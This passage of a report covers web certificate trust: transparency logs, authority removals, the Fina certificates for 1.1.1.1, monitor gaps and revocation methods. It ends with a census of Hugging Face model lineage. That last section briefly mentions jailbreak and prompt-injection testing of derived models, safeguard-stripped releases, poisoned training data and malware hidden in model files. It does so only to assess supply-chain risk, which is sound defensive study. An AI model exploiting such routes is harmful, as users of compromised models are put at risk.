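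The cases show that browser makers can remove even a market-leading issuer without breaking the web, provided that sites get time to switch. They don't show how many false certificates went unnoticed, or how many attackers gave up because they expected a log to expose them. They also don't separate the effect of logs from the effects of stricter rules and shorter certificate lifetimes, because all three arrived in the years after DigiNotar.

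### Removing an authority from a certain date

The last two rows of the table depend on a method that logs made practical. A browser maker that deletes an authority outright breaks every site using its certificates. Rejecting only certificates issued after a certain day would be less disruptive, but the authority writes the issue date into the certificate and could backdate it. Serrano and colleagues record cases in which authorities did this to get around a ban on an outdated hash function.

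The log timestamps are harder to fake than the authority's own date because the log's operator signs them, so Chrome can rely on the earliest timestamp in a certificate instead. For Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) set the cutoff at the end of 31 July 2025, Universal Time. If bank.example had a Netlock certificate with a timestamp from 20 July, Chrome would keep accepting it until it expired. A certificate first logged on 1 August would produce a full-page warning. Netlock would have needed a log operator's help to backdate it.

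Sites could also put off switching issuers by getting a new certificate just before the deadline, as Google acknowledged in its advice to them. Companies wanting to keep using either authority internally could override the block on their own computers. Google expected both authorities to keep following its rules while their old certificates were in use, and warned that it would speed up the removal if they didn't.

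This method works only if the older certificates are sound. It would have been useless against DigiNotar, whose false certificates were all issued before its removal and whose records were incomplete. It suits authorities that have become unreliable but still control their keys.

Google now also uses cut-off dates to end practices it no longer wants. Version 1.8 of its policy phases out roots used for other purposes besides websites, such as secure email. Firmaprofesional, a Spanish authority with seven certificates that broke this rule, reported the breach in 2026 and accepted a cut-off date of 30 September instead of asking for an exemption.

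### The Fina certificates

In 2025 a smaller case exposed weaknesses in almost every part of the system. It involved 1.1.1.1, an internet address where the American company Cloudflare runs a free directory service. Devices send it the name of a website and receive the site's numerical address. Some devices encrypt these queries and check a certificate for 1.1.1.1 to confirm that they have reached Cloudflare. An attacker who had a false certificate and could intercept the connection could read the queries and send people to the wrong sites.

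Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that Fina, Croatia's state-owned financial agency, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. The certificates also listed names such as test.hr and ssltest5, most of them unregistered, and at least one named a fictional company, TEST D.D. Fina said it had issued them for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong address.

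Fina cancelled five of the certificates within 33 minutes and four more after roughly three to six weeks. The remaining three were still valid when the incident was first reported. This pattern is consistent with testing, but it also means that Fina repeatedly created and cancelled certificates for somebody else's address over a year and a half, apparently without anyone there asking whose it was.

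All twelve certificates were in public logs. Cloudflare operates logs and sells a monitoring service that warns customers about unexpected certificates, so few companies were better placed to notice them. It missed them for three reasons. Its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses. For ordinary domain names, it received too many alerts for its staff to review by hand and had not built adequate filters. Because of the noise, it had also left alerts switched off for some of its own domains.

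A stranger noticed the certificates instead, but detection took more than 18 months. A post about them appeared on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare received private reports on 2 and 3 September and misfiled both. Its engineers finally responded to a message on a public mailing list about certificate logs, and declared an incident at 12:08 on 3 September. Within eight minutes they had notified Fina and Microsoft, and by 21:27 Microsoft had begun blocking the certificates. Fina cancelled the last of them the next morning, less than a day after Cloudflare declared the incident.

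Microsoft's part mattered because Windows accepted Fina as an authority. Google, Mozilla and Apple had not put Fina on their default lists, so the false certificates would not have worked in Chrome, Firefox or Safari with standard settings. The case is evidence for having several root programs, since three of them had limited the damage in advance, and equally for not letting any one of them have looser standards.

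Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates, but it could not rule this out because it would not have seen someone intercepting traffic close to the victim. Fina said it had destroyed the private keys, but Cloudflare had no way to check.

The discovery was also partly luck. Unlike browsers, most software that sends directory queries does not check for log timestamps, so the certificates would have worked just as well against that software if Fina had left them out of the logs. In its explanation, Fina even treated their appearance in the logs as part of the mistake. Cloudflare objected that publishing them was the one thing Fina had done right, and urged every root program that accepts Fina to make logging compulsory.

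### How much monitors miss

Cloudflare ignored entries that it could have found. Smaller site owners may also miss entries because the monitor they rely on does not show them. They can rarely run a monitor themselves. Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Certificate Transparency in the Wild*, calculated that even a carefully chosen minimum set of logs produced over 28 gigabytes of new records a day in 2018, and volumes have risen since. Treitz and Künnemann also consider it unrealistic for site owners to run a monitor that can do the full job.

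Li and colleagues therefore tested five public monitoring services by asking each for all the unexpired certificates of the 1,000 most popular websites. Nobody has a complete list, so they combined the five services' results and measured each service against the total. The best missed 12.6% of the certificates and the worst 52.3%. Results were better for less popular sites. All five services found the certificate when a name had only one, but a site under attack has at least two, its own and the false one.

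In *Certificate Transparency Revisited*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise over time, querying six monitors about nearly 4,000 websites every day for 52 days in early 2020 and collecting 964,050 different certificates. The table shows how many certificates each monitor left out at least once when it should have returned them, and how many it never returned.

| Monitor | Missed at least once | Never returned |
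|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0% |
| Google | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Censys | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| SSLMate Spotter | 32.2% | 0% |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 53.7% |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 39.9% |

The first column makes some of the monitors look worse than they were. All of crt.sh's omissions were delays, and nearly all ended within six days. Most of SSLMate's came from two searches that the service told the user had failed. The second column is more worrying. Entrust's monitor returned no more than 5,000 results for any search, and Facebook's lost certificates when it split long results into pages. Facebook fixed that fault after Sun and colleagues reported it.

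An attacker could have exploited some of the other faults. Entrust's monitor treated capital and lowercase letters as different, though browsers do not. A false certificate for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm" would have worked in a browser, but Facebook's security staff could have missed it when searching for their site's name in lowercase.

These figures describe the monitors of 2020, and some have since changed or closed. Both studies also probably understate the problem, because a certificate that every monitor missed would not appear in the combined list. But most of the missing certificates belonged to sites with thousands of them, so a small business with only a few had much less reason to worry.

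The delays also make faster logs less useful, because a site owner whose monitor takes several days to display a new entry gains little from a one-minute merge delay. Sun and colleagues propose independent "watchers", programs that send the same queries to several monitors and publish any differences. A site owner can do a simple version of this by using two monitors.

### Who should decide

A few American organisations make most of the decisions described here. Mueller (2026), in *The Emergence of Public Key Infrastructures*, argues that they took on a job many people had expected governments to do. In the mid-1990s lawyers and security experts proposed national hierarchies headed by government agencies, and Utah passed a law in 1995 to create its own. Commercial authorities and browser makers built a working system before such plans got far. Governments now take part mainly by running certificate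 authorities, on the same terms as companies.

Mueller's case for the private system is largely that it works across borders and reacts quickly. After DigiNotar, many people called for governments to step in, but the industry had tightened its rules and started building logs before any government acted. Root programs have no legal authority over certificate issuers, but they can enforce standards by threatening to remove them. Mueller also found that foreign issuers, especially American ones, issued most of the certificates in a sample of .cn websites, even though China's government insists on national control of the internet.

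That last finding can also support the opposite view, because it means that a few foreign companies could make a large part of the Chinese web inaccessible to ordinary browsers, and no Chinese institution could overrule them. Serrano and colleagues warn about the concentration of power in root programs and the resulting conflicts of interest. Google is the clearest example. It makes the most popular browser, runs a root program and several logs, and owns a certificate authority that competes with the ones it judges. The cases in the table show no sign that Google removed a rival to win customers, but an authority that suspected this could appeal only to a court.

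Some critics think root programs are too lenient. *Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?* argues that authorities often miss deadlines for cancelling faulty certificates without consequence, because the only serious penalty, full removal, is too drastic for most offences. Large authorities may even be too big to remove. The essay suggests intermediate penalties, such as limiting an offender to certificates that expire within 90, 30 or 10 days, or barring it from issuing certificates for .com addresses. Google could impose such penalties by restricting what Chrome accepts, and its early demand that Symantec log everything was one. Milder penalties would make punishment more proportionate, but they would also give root programs more discretion.

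In these cases, governments did not show better judgement than the private root programs. The Dutch government vouched for DigiNotar's public-service certificates and had to withdraw its assurance within days. The European Union included Fina on its list of approved trust providers. Private control was no guarantee either, since Microsoft's root program also accepted Fina, though the other three large root programs did not.

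The European Union has nevertheless limited browsers' freedom to decide which issuers to trust. Its 2024 revision of the eIDAS regulation, which covers electronic identity, obliges browsers to recognise a special class of website certificates from providers approved by member states. Browser makers and many security researchers objected that this could force browsers to accept an issuer they would otherwise remove. The final text allows browsers to take precautions when they have well-founded concerns about a security breach, but they must notify the authorities and explain their reasons. No law had previously required this of a root program.

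## Does cancelling a certificate work? Measurements from the web

Root programs seldom remove an authority, but authorities revoke individual certificates every day. On 31 October 2024, Mozilla's systems counted 903 million live certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones (Schanck, 2025, *Clubcards for the WebPKI*). Authorities revoked some of these after a private key was stolen and others for administrative reasons.

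If a thief copies a bank's private key, revoking the bank's certificate protects customers only if the bank notices the theft and requests the revocation, the certificate authority publishes it, and each customer's browser detects the revocation and rejects the certificate. For most of the web's history, browsers did this last step badly or not at all.

### Lists and live queries

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list. An authority publishes a signed file with the serial number of each certificate it has revoked, the time and sometimes the reason. A browser using this method has to download the right list and look for the certificate it has just received before it can show the page. The size of the lists makes this difficult. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that the median certificate's list took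 up 51 kilobytes and the largest list 76 megabytes. Mozilla's *CRLite* puts the combined size of today's roughly 3,000 lists at 300 megabytes, which a browser would have to download repeatedly to stay current.

The Online Certificate Status Protocol, or OCSP, replaces the download with a query about one certificate, which the authority answers with a short signed response. This saves data, but Mozilla found that the query typically delayed a connection by 100 milliseconds. The query also reveals to the authority which website someone at a particular internet address is visiting, and because queries usually travel unencrypted, anyone along the route can read them too. Investigators could estimate the number of DigiNotar's victims only because of this leak.

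A worse flaw in OCSP is that an attacker can block the check. Most browsers accepted a certificate if the authority's server did not answer, a practice known as soft-fail, because browser makers did not want users to lose access to a working website when that server was slow or down. Netcraft's *Certificate revocation* explains that someone exploiting a stolen key usually has to intercept the victim's traffic, and can block the status query from the same position. The check could still catch a site that had carelessly kept using a revoked certificate.

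A variant called stapling has the website fetch the signed answer and send it along with the certificate. That removes the privacy problem and most of the delay. But an impostor can leave the answer out, so browsers would have to require one. Certificates can include an instruction to require it, but earlier research cited in *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) found the authorities' servers too unreliable to support this. Few sites used stapling in March 2015, when Liu and colleagues found that only about 3% of certificates were hosted exclusively on servers that offered it.

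### What researchers found in 2014 and 2015

Liu and colleagues tested every part of this system. They took 74 scans of the internet from October 2013 to March 2015, extracted 5.07 million valid website certificates and checked them against the certificate authorities' revocation lists. By the end, more than 8% of unexpired certificates had been revoked, mostly because of a single bug. Before the bug became public, the share was a little over 1%, about the same as in Mozilla's count ten years later. Fewer than 1% of the certificates that sites were still using had been revoked.

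To test browsers, the researchers created their own root certificate, installed it in 30 combinations of browser and operating system, and set up 244 test cases. These included certificates on a revocation list and status servers that did not respond. No browser passed every test with its default settings. Firefox asked the status server about a site's own certificate but ignored revocation lists. Chrome checked little except "extended validation" certificates, which also vouch for the company behind the site. When no status was available for a site's own certificate, only recent versions of Internet Explorer reliably warned the user or refused to connect. None of the mobile browsers checked whether certificates had been revoked.

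Heartbleed, the bug behind most of those revocations, became public on 7 April 2014. It affected OpenSSL, the encryption software on many web servers. An attacker could send a tiny message, claim that it was much longer, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of whatever was next to it in the server's memory, possibly including the private key. OpenSSL kept no record of these messages, so site owners could not rule out that their key had been stolen. Every owner of an affected server needed to update the software, get a new certificate with a new key, and have the old certificate revoked.

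This gave researchers a rare chance to compare what site owners did with what they should have done. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, examined certificates from the million most popular websites. They inferred whether each server had run a vulnerable version from the features it supported. This method correctly identified 98% of 8,651 servers known to have been vulnerable.

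Researchers found 107,712 certificates whose keys could have leaked through the Heartbleed bug. Three weeks after the bug was announced, site owners had not replaced 73% of them, and 87% were still unrevoked. Of the certificates that owners did replace because of Heartbleed, 60% remained unrevoked, so a thief could still have used the old key. In 4.1% of cases the new certificate contained the old key, so replacing the certificate gave no protection if that key had leaked.

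Revocations also fell every weekend. Slow publishing by the authorities did not seem to be the bottleneck, because 95% of their revocation lists were less than a day old when Zhang and colleagues downloaded them. The researchers blamed the need for people to act, either at the websites or at the authorities. Nobody knows how many keys attackers stole, so the study measures neglected precautions rather than harm. But a fifth of the certificates that owners had replaced without revoking would stay valid for at least two more years.

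### Sending the list to the browser

Browser makers had by then started to collect revocations themselves and send them to users in advance. An attacker who blocks a query gains nothing if the browser already has the answer, and no authority learns which sites the user visits. The amount of data is again the difficulty.

Google chose to send Chrome only a selection of revocations, called CRLSets. Liu and colleagues found that it contained 0.35% of all revocations. In 2025 Mozilla put the share at about 1%, or 35,000 out of four million. These percentages understate how useful the selection is, because Google tries to pick the revocations that matter. In 2024 it began adding certificates that authorities had marked as having a compromised key, and said Chrome should block them within 24 to 48 hours. On 16 October that year, Schanck counted 28,575 certificates with this mark and 28,669 entries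 in Google's selection.

Browsers that select revocations by their stated reason depend on certificate authorities recording that reason correctly. Zhang and colleagues found that authorities gave key compromise as the reason for barely 1% of the revocations that followed Heartbleed, when they should have given it for all of them. Mozilla reports that about half of today's revocations have no stated reason, and argues that browsers therefore need the complete list.

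Firefox now has one. Its system, CRLite, shrinks the list by using the public logs. Mozilla's servers read the logs to learn which certificates exist and the revocation lists to learn which of them are revoked. They then build a compact file in two stages:

1. The first stage is a filter that flags every revoked certificate, but also flags some valid ones by mistake. Each extra bit per revoked certificate halves the number of mistakes.
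2. Because the logs tell Mozilla which certificates exist, its servers can run them all through the filter and find the mistakes in advance. The second stage stores about one bit for each flagged certificate, to separate the revoked ones from the valid ones.

If there are *n* certificates, of which *r* are revoked, and the filter spends *k* bits on each revoked one, the file needs roughly

*rk* + *r* + (*n* − *r*)/2^*k* bits.

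With the numbers from October 2024 and *k* = 6, the filter would wrongly flag one valid certificate in 64, or about 14 million. The total would be 52 + 9 + 14 = 75 million bits, a little over 9 megabytes. Schanck reduced this to 7.0 megabytes by encoding each authority's certificates separately, since some authorities revoke far more than others and one with no revocations needs almost no space. The smaller filter uses less than seven bits per revoked certificate, compared with about 300 for an entry in an ordinary list.

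Firefox does the lookup on the user's computer, so nobody else learns which site it concerns. In a trial with users of Nightly, Firefox's test version, CRLite handled 93% of revocation checks. Another 5% involved certificates missing from the file, probably because they were new or came from private authorities, and 2% came from users who had not yet downloaded it. Mozilla switched CRLite on for all desktop users with Firefox 137 in 2025. They download an average of 300 kilobytes a day, with updates every 12 hours. Mozilla has since prepared the same feature for Android, according to a request on its bug tracker.

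Live queries are disappearing. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025, mainly to protect privacy (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). It did not keep records of who had asked about which site, but a court could have forced it to. The service was also a burden to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. *Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking* (Ristić, 2025) suggests that the approaching shutdown may have pushed Mozilla to finish CRLite.

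By 2026, a browser could check quickly and privately whether nearly every public certificate had been revoked. But Chrome, which has far more users than Firefox, still relied on Google's selection of revoked certificates.

### DigiCert's missing underscore

When browsers enforce a revocation, any site that has not replaced its certificate goes down. Certificate authorities have held back from revoking for this reason. In 2020 Let's Encrypt announced that it would revoke over 3 million certificates because of a software bug, but according to *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* it revoked only 1.7 million. DigiCert faced the same choice in July 2024, but it had less time and a court was involved.

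DigiCert let customers prove control of a website name by adding a random value to the name's public directory records. In one version of the test, the value had to start with an underscore, but one of DigiCert's systems left it out. Some websites let users create their own subdomains, so without the underscore a user might be able to pass the test for a site that belonged to someone else. BTW Media reports that the mistake affected 83,267 certificates and 6,807 customers, and that the public record contains no finding that anyone exploited it. The industry's rules still required DigiCert to revoke the certificates within 24 hours.

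According to DigiCert's public report (Rowley, 2024), the company warned customers at 22:36 UTC on 29 July. At 11:33 the next morning, it learned that one customer, the health-benefits company Alegeus, had asked a court to block the revocation. The court issued a temporary restraining order that evening, before the 24-hour deadline. Within an hour, DigiCert gave itself 120 hours for all the certificates, not only those of Alegeus. It revoked the last of them on 3 August.

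Alegeus had argued that millions of people could lose access to their healthcare accounts, that the mistake was DigiCert's, and that a week's delay would hurt nobody. CA/Browser Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), slides for the industry's rule-making body, notes that the court did not see all the contract documents. DigiCert later confirmed that Alegeus had accepted terms allowing DigiCert to revoke certificates when the rules required it. Nobody in court represented the users of every affected site, whom a late revocation puts at risk.

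The order explains only part of the delay. A contributor to the discussion *Lawyers, (no) Guns, and Money and the CA system* argued that DigiCert should still have revoked every other customer's certificates on time. DigiCert said it had waited because hospitals, telecoms companies and other critical services could not replace theirs fast enough. It first tried to separate these customers from the rest, but too many claimed to be exceptional for its staff to review, so it gave nearly everyone until 3 August.

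DigiCert had asked Google's root program for its view. Google, which cannot grant exceptions, answered that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks and that this delay alone would not be grounds for punishment. The assurance about punishment mattered because Google had announced the removal of Entrust only a month earlier, partly for late revocations. Google's answer was realistic, but it also meant that the 24-hour rule could go unenforced when enough important customers were unprepared.

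Some customers took DigiCert's warning email for a scam, and others said they never received it. DigiCert said the main obstacle was that most organisations still requested and installed certificates by hand. It promised to support a standard that lets an authority tell a site's software to renew early. Critics replied that this would not help customers who had no such software. One suggested that DigiCert should have revoked all the affected certificates first and told customers afterwards, which would have avoided court action but caused thousands of sudden outages.

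Late revocations continued. Microsoft PKI Services, Microsoft's certificate authority, reported that it had not revoked a group of faulty certificates within the required five days. In October 2025 the Chinese authority SHECA missed a deadline and postponed revocation by about a week, according to *SHECA* (wangjiatai, 2025).

### Letting certificates expire

The alternative is to issue certificates that expire so soon that revoking them hardly matters. The longest permitted lifetime fell from 398 days to 200 in March 2026. It will fall to 100 days in 2027 and 47 in 2029, according to *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*. Let's Encrypt already offers certificates that last about six days.

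Suppose a thief copies the private key of bank.example and no browser checks revocation. If the certificate lasts *L* days and the theft happens *t* days after issue, the thief can pose as the bank for *L* − *t* days. This is at most *L* days, if the theft happens on the day of issue, and averages *L*/2 days if a theft is equally likely on any day.

| Certificate lifetime | Longest exposure | Average exposure | Certificates needed per year |
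|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | 398 days | 199 days | 1 |
| 47 days | 47 days | 23.5 days | 8 |
| 6 days | 6 days | 3 days | 61 |

Going from 398 days to 47 cuts the longest exposure by 88%, and going to six days cuts it by more than 98%.

A working revocation check can shorten exposure more than a 47-day lifetime does if the bank notices the theft quickly. If the bank discovers the theft after three days, the authority takes a day to revoke the certificate, and the customer's copy of Firefox gets its next update 12 hours later, the exposure lasts four and a half days, even if the certificate had more than a year to run. If the bank never notices, revocation doesn't help and the exposure is again 398 days. With a six-day certificate, revocation could save at most a day and a half in this example.

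The calculation assumes that the bank creates a new key whenever it renews its certificate. Zhang and colleagues found that, before Heartbleed, up to half of replacement certificates used the old key. A thief who has that key can download the new certificate from the bank's own site and keep impersonating the bank. Short lifetimes don't help either if the thief can still copy each new key from the server.

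Short-lived certificates also bring a new risk of outages. If a site tries to renew a six-day certificate halfway through and the renewal fails, it has three days to fix the problem before browsers start blocking visitors. A long breakdown at a large certificate authority could affect millions of sites. Renewing by hand at least 61 times a year is impractical, so a site needs software to automate it. The same software would also have let DigiCert's customers replace their certificates within the 24 hours they were given.

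Experience on the web suggests that cancelling a certificate works when the software that receives it checks whether it has been revoked and rejects it if so, and when the owner can replace it quickly enough that the certificate authority is willing to revoke it. If either condition fails, expiry limits the damage, as long as the owner changes the key.

Outside browsers, the first condition often fails. Alden (2025), in *Linux's missing CRL infrastructure*, reports that programs on Linux have no standard way to share revocation lists, which became a problem once Let's Encrypt stopped answering live queries. *Addressing Linux's Missing PKI Infrastructure* (2025) says the affected programs include download tools, programming languages and the software that installs system updates. Any of these without its own revocation check will accept a stolen certificate until it expires.

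## Counting public models and tracing their origins

No general rule requires developers to record AI models in a public log. The nearest thing to a register is the catalogue of Hugging Face, the largest model hub. Uploaders describe their own models there, and anyone can download the descriptions in bulk. Researchers have used this data to count public models and work out which ones were derived from others.

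### Three million models, most of them hardly used

Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 public models on 28 October 2026. The total had grown from 2.43 million in January to 2.96 million in August, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as cited by the analyst firm theCUBE Research. That is a net gain of about 2,500 a day. Each "model" in these totals is a repository, a folder of files under one name, and the same weights can be in dozens of repositories in different formats.

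Use is extremely unequal. In the summer figures, 1.5% of repositories (about 44,000) account for 99.2% of all downloads, and 85.6% have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. Hugging Face (2026) found in its spring report that the top 200 models made up 49.6% of downloads.

The spring report also put the share of models with fewer than 200 downloads at only about half, compared with 85.6% a few months later. Even if none of the million or so models added since the site passed two million had any users, the share could have risen only to about two-thirds, so Hugging Face probably changed how it counts. By either figure, a large part of the catalogue is almost unused.

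Download counts are a poor guide to which models need watching. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the summer report, reports that all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns text into numbers so that software can search the text, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, more than seven million a day. Much of that traffic must be automatic. Hugging Face acknowledges that automated systems inflate the counts for small models, for instance when a company's software downloads the same model for every test.

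Models with under a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. No model published in 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded, and 13 of those 25 date from 2022. A regulator who watched only the most popular repositories would therefore see a lot of old search software and might miss a highly capable model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Finding such models requires sorting by size or test results instead.

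### Family trees from declared parents

Each repository can have a model card, a documentation page that begins with a few machine-readable fields. One field names the base model, which the uploader altered to make this one, and another gives the kind of alteration. Hugging Face recognises four kinds: fine-tuning (further training), training a small add-on called an adapter, merging models, and quantisation (compression).

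Researchers build a family tree by downloading all the model cards and treating each declared parent as a link. If model C's card lists B as its parent and B's card lists A, then C descends from A, even if C's card doesn't list A. Merged models have several parents, so the tree is strictly speaking a network.

*A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers all 1,817,398 public models on the site on 25 June 2025. Of these, 540,838 had a declared parent. Fine-tuning, including adapters, accounted for 79% of that group, quantisation for 19% and merging for 2%. Another 1.25 million models had neither a declared parent nor a declared child. The other 31% of all models received 88% of the downloads.

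Chen and colleagues traced just over a million chains from an original model to a final descendant. The longest has 40 steps, all declared as fine-tuning. The average is six steps, but this is a misleading measure of how deep the trees are because it counts chains and not models. A model merged from ten parents lies at the end of at least ten chains, and the number multiplies if those parents are themselves merged. Merging is the main operation in nearly half of all chains, although it produced only 2% of the derivative models.

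Comparing the size of some large families with the number of models that declare the original as their direct parent shows their shape more clearly.

| Original model | Models in the family | Direct children |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B (Alibaba) | 32,554 | 32,497 |
| FLUX.1-dev (Black Forest Labs) | 32,325 | 32,173 |
| Gemma 2B (Google) | 23,872 | 23,792 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 13,725 | Fewer than 4,000 |

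In the three largest families, almost every member is one step from the original. In the Llama family, by contrast, at least 70% of members are two or more steps away, so tracing one of them depends on several uploaders in a row having filled in the field correctly. Chen and colleagues found 25,184 families, of which four-fifths have five members or fewer and 117 have more than a thousand.

The links also break when models are deleted. Chen and colleagues took weekly snapshots from March to July 2025, and in an average week uploaders added 27,311 models and deleted 6,190. About 127 of the deleted models had declared children, and deleting them left 528 descendants untraceable. A visitor to the site could not restore those links without an older copy of the catalogue.

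Changes to existing models are even harder to follow. About 8% of models had at least one substantive change after their first upload, but only 0.1% used the field that points users to a newer version. A repository's name therefore does not reliably identify a set of weights, so an investigator would need the hash of the exact files.

### What descendants inherit

A second census, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* by Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), covered 1.86 million models and borrowed its approach from evolutionary biology. It treated the details on a model card, such as the licence and the languages, as inherited traits and measured how they changed between a parent model and the models adapted from it. Models in the same family resembled one another, but siblings tended to resemble each other more than they resembled their parent, which suggests that the people who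 adapt models change the same traits in the same direction.

One of those traits was the licence, which sets the conditions on which others may use a work. Permissive licences require little more than a credit, while "copyleft" licences require anyone who distributes an altered version to offer it on the same or compatible terms. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) describes a further group written for AI models, which may forbid certain uses, limit commercial use above a certain number of users, or ban training a competing model on the output.

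Laufer and colleagues found that as models were adapted from earlier ones, their licences tended to shift from restrictive commercial terms to permissive or copyleft ones, often in breach of the parent model's licence. A company that reads only the card of the model it downloads may therefore believe it is free to do something the original developer has prohibited. To discover the breach, it would have to trace the model's ancestors and compare their licences. Model cards also became shorter and relied more on templates and generated text further from the original model.

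A model's behaviour is harder to predict from its parent than its paperwork is. Chen and colleagues compared parents and children in 105 pairs, using standard tests for invented facts, susceptibility to prompts that bypass refusals ("jailbreaks"), and obedience to hostile instructions hidden in a text. Training a small add-on left the parent's weaknesses about the same. Ordinary fine-tuning made them worse, and heavy compression, especially to 2 bits per weight, tended to raise the rates of invented facts and successful jailbreaks. Merged models were usually close to one parent's extreme rather than the average of the two.

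A safety test of the parent is therefore fairly weak evidence about the safety of a fine-tuned or merged child. But when somebody finds a flaw in a popular original, the family tree lists the models that may share the flaw and the accounts that published them.

### How often the parent is missing

The trees contain only what uploaders chose to declare. To find out how much is missing, Chen and colleagues randomly sampled 378 of the 24,686 most downloaded text-generation models. Two researchers independently looked for each model's true parent in developers' websites, code repositories and other documentation, and a third settled disagreements.

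Of the 378 models, 177 declared a parent, and 172 of those declarations were correct. The other 201 declared none, but 79 of them had one. The catalogue therefore recorded 172 of the 251 known parent links, or 68.5%. A declared parent is very likely to be the real one, but a missing declaration is only weak evidence that a model has no parent.

The true share of missing parents is probably higher. The researchers worked from public documents and their own expertise, so they would have missed parents that uploaders deliberately hid, which can only be detected by testing the models themselves. The sample also came from the most popular tenth of text models, and Stalnaker and colleagues cite earlier research showing that less popular models are more likely to have incomplete documentation. If 79 in every 201 of the 1.25 million unconnected models had an undeclared parent, there would be about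 half a million hidden descendants, nearly as many as the declared ones. This is only a rough guess, since popular text models are not typical of the catalogue.

Many of the omissions look innocent. Even Google did not link gemma-2b-it, a version of Gemma trained to follow instructions, to the model it came from. Hugging Face's list of alterations also has no entry for converting a model to another file format, so some uploaders leave the field empty and others choose the wrong kind. One converted copy of Qwen3-0.6B is listed as a fine-tuned model, although nobody had trained it further.

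Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one, does not fit the list either. Stalnaker and colleagues count it as a form of dependence between models, and point out that such dependence can be circular, when one model's output enters the data that trains later versions of others. The new model need not contain any of the old one's weights, so whether the old model counts as a parent depends on the purpose. The link may matter a great deal for copyright or a developer's terms of use, but deleting or correcting the old model's files would not change the new one.

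### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. Companies can use it to check quickly whether their software contains a component with a newly discovered flaw. An AI bill of materials does the same for a model. It would typically name the parent models, training datasets, licences and software needed to run the model, with hashes for the files. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for software lists, both have fields for AI models.

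Suppose a hospital runs a fine-tuned model and learns that one of the datasets used to build it contained examples planted to make models misbehave. If the hospital had a complete bill of materials for every model it runs, it could find the affected ones by searching for the dataset's name, instead of having staff read model cards and write to their developers.

For most public models, the obvious source of information for such a list is the model card. Chen and colleagues' check of the 378 popular text models shows that a program filling in the list from these cards would have to leave much of it blank.

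| Information | Models for which it is needed | Share missing |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | All 378 | 28% |
| Performance results | All 378 | 83% |
| Training dataset | 371 | 77% |
| Prompt template | 311 | 34% |
| Parent model | 251 with an established or declared parent | 31% |

A prompt template is the input layout a model expects, and without it the model may work badly or resist attacks less well. Of the 378 models, 363 (96%) had something missing or wrong. These were widely used models of the most common type, so abandoned student projects can't explain the result. Chen and colleagues want hubs to show a bill of materials for every model, listing its history, licence, parent models and test results. The hub could supply some of this itself, such as hashes and dates. But only the developer knows what data the model was trained on, and many developers have legal or commercial reasons not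 to say.

A complete model card can also be inaccurate. The uploader writes it, and very few models carry a signature that would tie its statements to an identifiable developer. A bill of materials generated from an unsigned card contains the same unverified claims in a different format.

A useful list would have to cover code as well as weights, because loading a model can mean running a program. An older file format, Python's "pickle", can contain instructions that the computer runs when someone opens the file. A newer one, safetensors, avoids this danger by storing the weights as plain data. But some repositories include their own Python files, which the user has to run because the standard software doesn't support the model's design. Stalnaker and colleagues also mention research on malware that attackers hide in the weights and assemble when the model runs. In all these cases, the model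 might answer every question harmlessly while the code that came with it steals passwords, and a record of the model's ancestry wouldn't show this.

### Many makers, one distributor

People who alter models now matter more than a list of the big developers would suggest. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traces weekly downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025, 2.2 billion downloads in all. Hugging Face's spring report draws on this work to show that independent or unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. Many of these developers compress or adapt the large companies' models to run on ordinary hardware.

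In the listing from 28 October, for example, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, then less than two weeks old, had 117,000 downloads, while a compressed version by ISTA-DASLab, a research group in Austria, had 1.38 million. The same page listed two versions whose makers advertised that they had removed the safeguards. Download counts differ between file formats, so the ratio is rough, but a user of this model may well have got it from someone other than DeepSeek. The same is true of Alibaba's Qwen family. The AI Wire reports that the hub had 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, and that Alibaba's own team had published 54 of them.

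Distribution through the hub is nevertheless concentrated in a few accounts. A community analysis on Hugging Face found that the 50 most downloaded accounts received 80% of all downloads. Constellation Research quotes the summer report as ranking Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train versions of other developers' models, as the third-largest source of derivatives after Qwen and Google. A mistake or a break-in at such an account could affect many users who have never heard of it.

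All these accounts also depend on the company that runs the hub. Nvidia, the chipmaker, has agreed to buy Hugging Face and has promised to keep it open, but its other interests raise doubts. Nvidia and its competitor AMD each published more than 200 new models in the first seven months of 2026, more than anyone else, and The AI Wire describes these releases as demonstrations of their chips. As owner, Nvidia would control how the site ranks and presents both its own models and AMD's.

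All the censuses described here relied on Hugging Face letting outsiders copy its model cards and download figures. An owner of the platform could keep a promise of openness for uploads and downloads but still restrict access to these records, and no other source could replace them.

### What a census misses

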